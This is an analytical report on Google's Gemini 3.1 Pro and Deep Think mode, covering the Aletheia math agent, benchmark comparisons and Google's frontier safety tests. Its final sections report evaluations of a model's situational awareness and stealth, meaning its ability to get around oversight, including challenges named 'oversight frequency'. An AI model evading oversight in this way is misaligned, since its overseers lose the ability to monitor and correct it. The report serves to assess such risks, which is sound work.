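Feng and colleagues separated the verifier from the generator because they noticed that a model often recognises flaws in its finished answer that it overlooked while writing it. They suggest this may happen because training rewards the model for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning acts as misleading support for a wrong conclusion.

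On the 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any level of compute. On a harder internal test of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems but got more than 82% of those answers right. The researchers think it is worth giving fewer answers to make them more reliable, because experts have little time to check proofs.

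The researchers also gave Deep Think 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved, a selection that favours Aletheia. Deep Think solved eight, using the same base model and about twice the compute. Four of the five problems it missed already had solutions in the published literature, so Aletheia's ability to search may explain as much of the difference as its verifier. Deep Think solved three of the four problems where Aletheia had found something apparently new.

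The 13 problems came from a larger trial in December 2025, when the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 questions listed as open in a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The verifier approved 212 answers. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but missed the point of the question, often by reading it in a way that made it trivial. The remaining 13 answered what Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of these problems already had solutions in the literature, and the other four solutions were new as far as the team could tell. None was substantial enough for a research paper of its own.

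The verifier usefully discarded about 70% of the problems, but roughly two-thirds of what it approved was wrong. Misreading 50 of the questions looks like the kind of mistake a generator and a verifier would share if they used the same network.

Aletheia did better on some individual problems. It calculated eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, without human help beyond the questions themselves. In a project on independent sets (sets of points in a network with no two directly connected), it supplied the strategy and two mathematicians worked out the rigorous proof. Humans wrote all the resulting papers.

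A cleaner test came in February 2026 with FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not yet published the solutions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of the agent, each on a different Gemini model. Nobody intervened while the agent worked. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems and no solution to the other four.

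| Work | Gemini model | Result | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | November 2025 base model | 13 meaningful solutions out of 700, 4 apparently new | Grading, literature checks and some minor corrections |
| Eigenweights | November 2025 base model | Complete solution | Posing the questions and writing the paper |
| Independent sets | November 2025 base model | Outline with the main ideas | Full proof and paper |
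| FirstProof, run A | Base model of the February Deep Think | 4 of 10 correct | Grading only |
| FirstProof, run B | January 2026 base model | 5 of 10 correct, one disputed | Grading only |

Google's headline figure of six out of ten came from taking the better answer from the two runs. The researchers chose using their own expertise, so the figure includes some human selection. Experts disagreed about one of the six, which five out of seven accepted. The choice mattered because each run contained at least one answer that Aletheia had approved and the experts rejected.

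The January model did better than the February one, but a difference of one problem in ten is too small to show which is better. Both runs were far more accurate than the December trial. Google had improved both the agent and the models since then, and the problems were different, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

Feng and colleagues identify these models by month, not product name. Run A used the same base model as the February Deep Think. If Google's product page is right about what Deep Think runs on, that base model was Gemini 3.1 Pro or a closely related model, in use at least six days before 3.1 Pro's public release. The separate January model also confirms that Google was using several versions of the network that winter. The Erdős and eigenweights results are therefore poor evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Google announced them in the same week as the Deep Think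 upgrade.

Aletheia also differs from the Deep Think that subscribers could use, because it adds a separate verifier and its own search tools. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes Google's later move towards making such agents part of a larger workspace for mathematicians.

### Is the high thinking level a small Deep Think?

VentureBeat did not cite a source for its "mini version" comparison between the high thinking level and Deep Think. It also wrote that Google had overhauled the high level and that the new medium level was similar to the old high level.

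The comparison is a fair rough guide to the setting's purpose, because both options let a model reason for longer on hard problems. Google Cloud recommends the high level for tasks that developers might previously have given to "specialized reasoning models".

As a description of how the setting works, it has little support:

| | High thinking level | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Lets the model use more thinking tokens | Lets the system explore several hypotheses in parallel, for longer |
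| How it combines ideas | No combining step described | Revises and combines them; details undisclosed |

Google Cloud doesn't mention parallel reasoning in its description of the high thinking level. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google labels the ordinary benchmark scores "Thinking (High)", not Deep Think. Deep Think did no better than the model without it in the card's hacking tests, so the mode isn't stronger on every task.

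Token use is the best outside evidence on whether Google turned the high level into a small Deep Think. If it had, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have used many more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the two used roughly the same number on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored significantly higher. An average over many tests could hide longer reasoning on the hardest questions, but a general overhaul of the high level would probably have raised it. The result fits better with a network that gets more out of about the same amount of reasoning.

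A developer could get closer to what Deep Think does, on a small scale, by sending the same question to Gemini 3.1 Pro eight times at the high thinking level and asking the model to compare the answers. At 26 cents per request, as in the earlier price example, the eight requests would cost about $2.08, plus the cost of the comparison.

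## Benchmark comparisons: how much came from the model and how much from the mode

Separating the model's contribution from the mode's requires scores on the same test for the old and new models, each with and without Deep Think. All four scores are available for ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam. On ARC-AGI-2, where scores rose the most, the new model accounts for between 74% and 86% of the improvement, depending on the method of calculation. Deep Think accounts for the rest, at a far higher price per puzzle.

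### Four scores on ARC-AGI-2

| | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think | Added by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% at $0.81 per puzzle | 45.1% at about $80 | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% at $0.96 | 84.6% at $13.62 | 7.5 points |
| Added by the new model | 46.0 points | 39.5 points | |

The version of Deep Think that Google previewed in November 2025 and opened to subscribers in December scored 45.1%. The February version scored 84.6%, and its place in the table is based on the assumption that it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Google's product page indicates.

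*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost of $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro. The November Deep Think cost roughly 100 times as much, or about $80. The $0.96 figure comes from the ARC Prize announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives $13.62 for the February Deep Think.

The February Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro alone. If the model change is counted first and the mode second, the model accounts for 46.0 of those points, or 86%. In the opposite order, it accounts for 39.5 points, or 74%. Neither order is the right one, so the model's share is best given as a range, with a midpoint of about 80%.

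Deep Think added fewer points to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Gemini 3 Pro, as one would expect when fewer failures are left to fix. But it removed a larger share of those failures, about 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with about 20% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The new model and the Deep Think mode differ much more in added cost than in added score. Moving from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 15 cents per puzzle attempted, or about 33 cents for each additional puzzle solved. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the February Deep Think added $12.66 per puzzle attempted, or about $169 for each additional puzzle solved. Across all 120 puzzles, Deep Think solved nine more for about $1,500 extra. For the November version, which ran on the old model, the same calculation gives roughly $570 per additional puzzle.

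*Gemini Takes the Lead* concludes that users should keep Deep Think for the hardest problems. This works best when a user can tell that Gemini 3.1 Pro has failed. Sending Deep Think only the 23% of puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong would lower the price of each additional solution to about $42, if those puzzles cost no more than average. They would probably cost more, but the saving could still be large.

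Some of Deep Think's cost comes from puzzles that don't need it. ARC Prize (2025) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think solved with 138,000. At the ordinary output price of $12 per million tokens, those tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent for Gemini 3 Pro and $1.66 for Deep Think.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost 19% more per puzzle than its predecessor at the same token prices, so it presumably reasoned for somewhat longer. The extra reasoning can't plausibly explain a gain of 46 points, since spending about 100 times as much on the old model raised its score by only 14 points.

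Work by an outside company, Poetiq, also suggests how much a mode could have improved Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq wrote open-source software that runs the model in a refinement loop, repeatedly improving a candidate solution using feedback on how well it works. Chollet and colleagues verified a score of 54% at $31 per puzzle, better than the November Deep Think at less than half the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher without any such software, for under a dollar per puzzle. If the February upgrade had been Gemini 3 Pro with better scaffolding, as some observers assumed, the scaffolding would have had to add more than twice as many points as Poetiq's did.

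### Weak points in the ARC-AGI-2 comparison

The November Deep Think score is the least reliable of the four. ARC Prize warns on its leaderboard that results marked "preview" are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. In its review of 2025, the foundation named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Deep Think's 45.1% was higher, so the foundation evidently did not count it.

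Doshi also noted that the same score was achieved "with code execution", whereas ARC Prize's policy is to test models without tools by default and to declare any exception. If the November Deep Think could run code and the other systems could not, some of its 14-point advantage came from the tool. Correcting for this would reduce the mode's share of the improvement and increase the model's.

The mode also seems to have changed between November and February. Its cost per puzzle fell to about a sixth, perhaps because it explored fewer lines of reasoning or the new model reached its answers sooner. The four scores therefore don't come from applying the same procedure to two models. With the November budget, the February Deep Think might have added more than 7.5 points.

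Chance also affects the scores, because ARC Prize runs each system only once. If each of the 120 puzzles is treated as either solved or failed, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points for the mode's 7.5-point gain and about ±11 points for the model's 46-point gain. The true margins are probably smaller, since all the systems faced the same puzzles. Even so, luck could easily explain why the mode's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.5 points, but it could not explain the gain from the new model.

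The dollar figures for Deep Think are also uncertain, because ARC Prize normally calculates costs from public retail prices and Google has not published a price per token for the mode. A note on the leaderboard describes some costs as provisional estimates "based on Gemini 3 Pro pricing", for a model that the foundation would retest after its release. That model is almost certainly a version of Deep Think, most likely the November preview. The February version had no public price either, so its $13.62 probably depends on a similar assumption. If Google charged twice the assumed price for Deep Think's tokens, each additional puzzle would cost about $350 instead of $169. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.96 is much more reliable because its token price is public.

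Two experiments would separate the model's contribution from the mode's more clearly, but the published tables include neither. One is to run the February procedure on Gemini 3 Pro. The other is to spend $13.62 per puzzle on about 14 separate attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose among the answers by a simple rule, and compare the score with Deep Think's to see whether Google's procedure adds anything beyond repeated attempts.

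### The same comparison on two other tests

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains are smaller and the split is more even. These are the scores without tools:

| | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think | Added by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 41.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 48.4% | 4.0 points |
| Added by the new model | 6.9 points | 7.4 points | |

The new model accounts for 63% to 68% of the total improvement of 10.9 points, so it contributed more than the mode, but by a smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-2. The mode added about the same number of points to each model. All four systems failed more than half the questions, so the mode had plenty of room to help. It may have helped so little because many of the questions depend on specialist knowledge, and reasoning for longer can't always make up for a missing fact.

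Google DeepMind took Gemini 3 Pro's score from a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI but measured Deep Think's score itself. If the two companies graded answers even slightly differently, an estimated effect of 3.5 or 4 points could be noticeably off.

ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, shows what happens when a model is already close to a perfect score:

| | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think | Added by the mode |
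|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% at $0.49 per puzzle | 87.5% at about $44 | 12.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% at $0.52 | 96.0% at $7.17 | −2.0 points |
| Added by the new model | 23.0 points | 8.5 points | |

The figures for the older model come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a post on an online forum, which gives the $44 only as a presumption. In November, Deep Think made a substantial difference. By February, the new model could solve nearly everything without Deep Think, which cost almost 14 times as much and scored slightly lower. The mode clearly didn't help, but the two-point gap is small enough to be chance, so it is not good evidence that Deep Think makes answers worse.

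### Why Google's Deep Think table is misleading on this question

Because Google DeepMind's product page compares the February Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, every gap there combines the new model with the mode. For four of the results, one can add the missing score for Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google's page about that model:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February Deep Think | Gap over the old model | Gap over the new model |
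|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% | 53.5 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code | 45.8% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2512 | Not listed | 3455 | 943 | Unknown |
| Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 14.3% | Not listed | 81.5% | 67.2 | Unknown |
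| Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 76.3% | Not listed | 87.7% | 11.4 | Unknown |
| Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6% | Not listed | 82.8% | 13.2 | Unknown |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | 39.5% | Not listed | 50.5% | 11.0 | Unknown |

Deep Think scored about a tenth higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the model underneath it. Someone who saw only the comparison with the old model could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that Deep Think more than doubles a model's score.

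The Decoder made a mistake of this kind about MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. It noticed that Deep Think barely beat Gemini 3 Pro there and inferred that the "thinking upgrades" concentrated on abstract reasoning more than visual processing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored half a point lower than Gemini 3 Pro on the same test, so Deep Think's weak result reflects the underlying model at least as much as the mode.

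The Codeforces result is harder to divide between the model and the mode. Codeforces uses Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a jump of 943 is very large. Google also has a result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on LiveCodeBench Pro, which takes its problems from Codeforces and two other contests. The rating there rose by 448 with the new model, from 2439 to 2887. If the new model improved by a similar amount on Codeforces, it accounts for a little under half of the jump and the mode accounts for the rest. This is a rough guess because the two tests use different problems, but it suggests that the mode matters more in competitive programming than on ARC-AGI-2.

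The Mathematical Olympiad may be another case where the mode contributes a lot. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 60.7% on the same six problems, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only 14.3% without the mode, although the older system also had special training in mathematics. Google measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 71.4% on its highest ordinary reasoning setting, so a good enough model can evidently do well on these problems without a separate product like Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore have closed much of the gap by itself, but we would need its own score to know.

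Gemini 3 Pro's score was also low because Google measured it using single attempts. It would probably have scored higher with the best-of-32 method Google had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the February jump would have been smaller.

### What the new model improved without Deep Think

Google's page for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares it with Gemini 3 Pro at the same thinking level, high, so the mode plays no part in the differences. Apart from the tests already covered, these are the main results:

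| Test | What it involves | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Long professional tasks | 18.4% | 33.5% |
| MCP Atlas | Tasks that need several software tools | 54.1% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Programming through a command line | 56.9% | 68.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Varied software engineering tasks | 43.3% | 54.2% |
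| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| τ2-bench, retail | Customer service with tools | 85.3% | 90.8% |
| τ2-bench, telecom | Customer service with tools | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 56% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| MMMLU | Questions in many languages | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Finding details in long documents | 77.0% | 84.9% |
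| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | The same, in far longer documents | 26.3% | 26.3% |

The improvement is broad, and many of the larger gains are on tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, though none comes close to the 46-point gain on ARC-AGI-2. Google's launch post called the ARC-AGI-2 result "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". That claim is too broad, because although the ARC-AGI-2 score more than doubled, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, which also tests reasoning, rose by about a fifth.

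Gemini 3.1 Pro did best against other companies' models on ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Opus 4.6, at a slightly lower reasoning setting, scored 69.2% at $3.47 per puzzle, more than three times the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also included tests on which Gemini 3.1 Pro lost. Opus 4.6 led 53.1% to 51.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led 1633 to 1317 on GDPval-AA, a rating based on expert tasks.

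### How Google tested Deep Think

In its note on test methods, Google DeepMind says that Gemini's scores are "pass@1" unless otherwise specified, meaning that the system gets one attempt per question. For small tests, Google averaged the results of several complete runs, which reduces the effect of luck without counting only the best attempt.

With Deep Think, "one attempt" means one final answer, however many approaches the mode explored first. Pass@1 scores therefore reflect what a user would receive, but they don't compare Deep Think with an ordinary model at equal computation.

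| Test | Questions | Attempts | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | Average of 4 runs | Independent experts |
| Physics Olympiad, theory | 3 | Average of 8 runs | Gemini |
| Chemistry Olympiad, theory | 9 | Average of 8 runs | Gemini |
| Codeforces | 222 | One | Not stated |
| CMT-Benchmark | Not stated | Eight, at least one correct | Gemini |

CMT-Benchmark is the exception to the one-attempt rule. Google counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, so a user who gets one answer should expect a success rate below the reported 50.5%. Google scored every model this way, which makes the comparison fairer but probably understates the benefit of the mode, because eight attempts give the ordinary model some of the variety that Deep Think already produces within a single attempt.

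Using Gemini as the judge again raises the problem of shared mistakes. Google asked independent experts to confirm that Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard in physics and chemistry, but it mentions no such check for CMT-Benchmark. Any leniency towards Gemini's mistakes would probably affect both Gemini systems, so it would distort comparisons with rivals more than the comparison between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

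For Codeforces, Google used problems of at least medium difficulty from contests between April and October 2025. Both systems would have solved most of the easy problems, so including them would have added little information about the difference between the two.

ARC Prize's conditions differ from Google's. It allows both people and models two attempts at each test grid, and it adds no software around the model beyond what the provider runs. It also ran the ARC-AGI-2 tests itself, whereas Google measured most of the other Deep Think scores in-house. That makes ARC-AGI-2 the best-controlled of Google's headline results, despite the problems with the November entry.

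### Whether Google trained the model on similar puzzles

A model can improve on ARC-AGI-2 because it reasons better in general or because it was trained on similar puzzles. Either way, the gain comes from the model, so the split between model and mode stays the same. But the 46-point gain is better evidence of improvement on other tasks if it came from better general reasoning.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, it presented the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of colours or of the ARC tests. Deep Think still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working, which are the correct names for those digits in ARC's colour scheme. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the underlying model, but it could not tell whether Google had included the data on purpose or how much the data helped.

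Keeping the scored puzzles unpublished prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on the public puzzles or on thousands of new ones generated in the same style. This kind of practice clearly works. The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 competition, a team called NVARC, relied heavily on artificial training data, and their small, purpose-built system scored 24% on a fully private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle.

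The scored puzzles could also leak, since the foundation has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. It requires the companies not to keep the puzzles and watches for unusual changes in the gap between scores on public and unpublished puzzles. It acknowledges that some may still leak over time, so it calls the set "semi-private".

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis* goes further and suggests that Google may have distilled into Gemini 3 a search procedure that generates many candidate solutions and improves the promising ones. If so, the model itself would have learned to do part of what a mode does. The argument rests on Gemini 3's large lead over its rivals in November, but other causes could explain that lead, and by February Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached nearly 69%.

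Practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of the 46-point gain on ARC-AGI-2, and would explain why that score rose so much more than others. It can't explain the gains in web search, tool use and programming, which have little in common with coloured grids. The new model was better across many tasks, but probably by less than the ARC-AGI-2 gain suggests.

### Later results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

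The February scores were exceptional only briefly. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. With scores this close to 100%, the test is no longer much help in determining which of the leading models is best.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a more informative comparison. It belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, yet in August 2026 it scored 84.6%, the same as the February version of Deep Think. Six months of work on the models had allowed a Flash model to match a slow, expensive mode.

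ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in early 2026, replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it, and scores higher for using fewer actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's strongest general model at the time, but success on ARC-AGI-2 had not carried over to the interactive games, and ARC Prize's chart of AI results only went up to 3%.

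Scores on the new test also rose quickly, partly because of the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost. This 37-point gain, with no change of model, is about five times what Deep Think added to Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The small gain from Deep Think in February was therefore specific to that mode, that model and those puzzles.

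## Safety tests of the shared model

Google released the February Deep Think to subscribers without a safety report. It published results a week later in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, mostly from tests in Deep Think mode. The model reached none of the danger levels in Google's safety rules. The delay started an argument about whether a company has to test an upgraded mode like a new model.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

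Google DeepMind tests its strongest models for severe risks, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack, under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024. Version 3.0, from September 2025, was in force when both products came out in February.

The rules are built around critical capability levels. To set one, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. A model at that level could pose a heightened risk unless Google adds protections, such as monitoring or tighter security. These are the levels for each area of risk, with the wording for manipulation and AI research taken from the April 2026 version:

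| Area of risk | What a model at the critical level could do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
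| AI research | Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Reason well enough about its own situation to get around human oversight |

Google DeepMind can't run its full tests on every version of a model, so it also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. Suppose a critical level corresponds to 100 points on some test, and models gain at most 20 points between rounds of testing. If the alert threshold is 80, a model that scores 79 is safe by this measure, and so is any model Google builds before the next round. Google DeepMind calls the gap a "safety buffer". The buffer fails if something adds more than 20 points between rounds, and a new mode could do that without further training.

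According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind runs these tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and assesses later versions again if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

### The week between the two releases

On 12 February, Google announced record benchmark scores for Deep Think but published no safety results with them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked publicly whether there was a system card (another name for a model card) and said it "seems nuts" if Google had not produced one. His wider complaint was that companies attract criticism for the risks they disclose, so disclosure becomes a disadvantage if companies that publish nothing escape criticism.

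Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its first response. Google then said that the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that Google had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz does not quote Google or say what error it corrected, so it is unclear why Google thought the framework did not apply. He welcomed the tests but said that the delay and the claim that they were optional were both unacceptable.

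Google had handled earlier releases of Deep Think differently. Google DeepMind's model card for the Gemini 2.5 version is dated 1 August 2025, the month that version came out. In November, Google gave the first Gemini 3 version to safety testers before releasing it to subscribers, as Pichai and colleagues announced.

Google had also delayed test results for an earlier model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that a spokesperson described tests done before the release and promised a report later. In both cases, outsiders had to wait to see any results from the tests Google said it had done.

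By February 2026, publishing late could also be a legal problem. According to National Law Review, a California law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a "new or substantially modified frontier model". The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two days before the Deep Think upgrade, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking this law with its latest coding model.

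Whether Google had the same duty on 12 February depends partly on what it released that day. An upgrade to the mode alone would arguably not have been a new or modified model, but Google's product page indicates that the mode ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced. Google has not published how much computation it used for training, so outsiders can't be sure that the law covered the model.

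The new network also makes Google's position on its own framework harder to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 and improved on many other tests, which looks like a "material increase in performance". Google might have run quick checks and concluded that dangerous abilities had grown much less than general ones. If so, it could have published that reasoning on the day of release.

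### Brown and Mowshowitz on testing a mode

Brown, the OpenAI researcher who answered the complaints about Google by calling for tests at high spending, thought safety frameworks were out of date. Companies had written most of them around 2023, before spending more on inference made much difference. By 2026 the same model could perform very differently depending on how long it reasoned, and Brown cited the lowest and highest settings of GPT-5.2 as an example. Anyone willing to build the software and pay for the computation could already go well beyond Deep Think.

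In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) says that safety tests typically use less than $100 of inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Brown also expects prices to fall so fast that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 a year later. Google's mathematics results are consistent with this, since Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computation to reach the same score after six months.

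At $1,000 per task, a single run through a 120-task test would cost $120,000, and nobody could afford many tests at $10 million each. Brown therefore suggests plotting performance against compute for safety tests as well as benchmarks, and extrapolating from affordable budgets to larger ones. These projections can be wrong because gains from extra inference often level off at a point that is hard to predict. Brown also concedes in the slides that the only sure way to learn how a model behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month.

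Mowshowitz replied while he still believed that only the scaffold had changed. He argued that if outsiders could build a scaffold as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one from the start, and other companies should do the same with their models. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, he argued, it needed its own tests.

He also disputed the idea that a ready-made mode changes little. Much of the difficulty of using more inference is working out how to do it well, and a product like Deep Think removes that difficulty for everyone, including people with bad intentions. The price can be low too. A subscriber who paid $249.99 for a month and used all ten daily prompts would pay about 83 cents per prompt, whereas ARC Prize put the cost of Deep Think at $13.62 per puzzle. However, the cap of ten prompts a day made large-scale misuse through the app difficult.

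Both arguments assumed that the upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but it ran on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brown's general rule would have required high-budget tests of that model before its first release, which was inside Deep Think on 12 February. Mowshowitz's conclusion is now easier to support, because a new model needs testing however good the scaffold is. His point about convenience now applies only to whatever Deep Think adds to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

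Google's experience with an earlier model supports testing modes directly. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Gemini system to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. That version of Deep Think had extra training as well as more inference compute, so the mode alone may not explain the result, but tests of the ordinary model would have missed it.

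### What Google found in each area of risk

In the February card, Google DeepMind gives results for Deep Think mode in every area, but for the model without it only in cyber.

Google DeepMind found that the model in Deep Think mode could give "highly accurate and actionable information" about weapons. But it did not give new or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages, so it stayed below the alert threshold. In November, Google DeepMind had called Gemini 3 Pro's information accurate but only "occasionally actionable", which suggests that the new system was more useful to a would-be attacker.

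The alert threshold had also changed. Google DeepMind revised its method in September 2025 to focus more on expected real-world harm, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro fell below a threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached under the old one. The February result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro knew less about weapons than the 2025 system.

#### Cyberattacks

Gemini models had been above the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Once a model passes an alert threshold, the safety buffer no longer provides reassurance, so Google has to show directly that the model is below the critical level. Google DeepMind therefore did extra testing and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below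 the critical level.

Deep Think did not make the model more capable at these tasks, even with a lot of inference compute. After accounting for cost, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. Cost matters because Google DeepMind is mainly concerned that AI could make major attacks cheaper. To set the critical level, it studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much AI might save.

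A more capable mode could still be worse value for an attacker. Suppose that the ordinary model solves a challenge 20% of the time for $1, and Deep Think solves it 30% of the time for $14, roughly the price ratio on ARC-AGI-2. For $14, an attacker could run the ordinary model 14 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96%. Repeated attempts work well in hacking because the attacker can usually see which one succeeded. Google DeepMind does not explain how it adjusted for cost. In its tests, unlike in this example, Deep Think showed no advantage even before the adjustment.

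#### Manipulation

In the manipulation tests, Google DeepMind compared the model's effect on people's beliefs with that of a baseline without AI. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The typical effect was presumably smaller. If 20% of people changed their minds in the baseline (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 3.6 would raise the share to about 47%, which is less than 3.6 times as many people.

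#### AI research

Google DeepMind tested the model's ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it sped up a program that fine-tunes a language model, cutting the running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human solution took 94 seconds.

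Google DeepMind judged the average to be below the alert threshold but did not say what the threshold was. In November it had placed Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the threshold, and in February it wrote only that the new model "remains beneath" it, so the margin may have shrunk. Beating a human solution on short, well-defined tasks is still much easier than automating a research team.

The cyber result raises another doubt about the RE-Bench score of 1.27. RE-Bench tasks also require long sequences of actions with tools, so if Deep Think doesn't help with hacking, it may not help with these tasks either. The ordinary model might have scored higher for the same money, but the model card doesn't report its score.

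#### Misalignment

Google DeepMind tests two abilities that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would need to cause serious harm. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

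Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode did about as well as its predecessor on stealth but better on situational awareness. It succeeded almost every time on three challenges ("max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency") that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on other challenges were inconsistent, which kept it below the alert threshold. The flat stealth result is the more reassuring of the two, because Google DeepMind's researchers think severe harm would take only basic situational awareness but stealth at the level of the best humans. These tests measure whether a model could evade oversight if it tried, but provide little evidence about whether it would.

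### Everyday content safety

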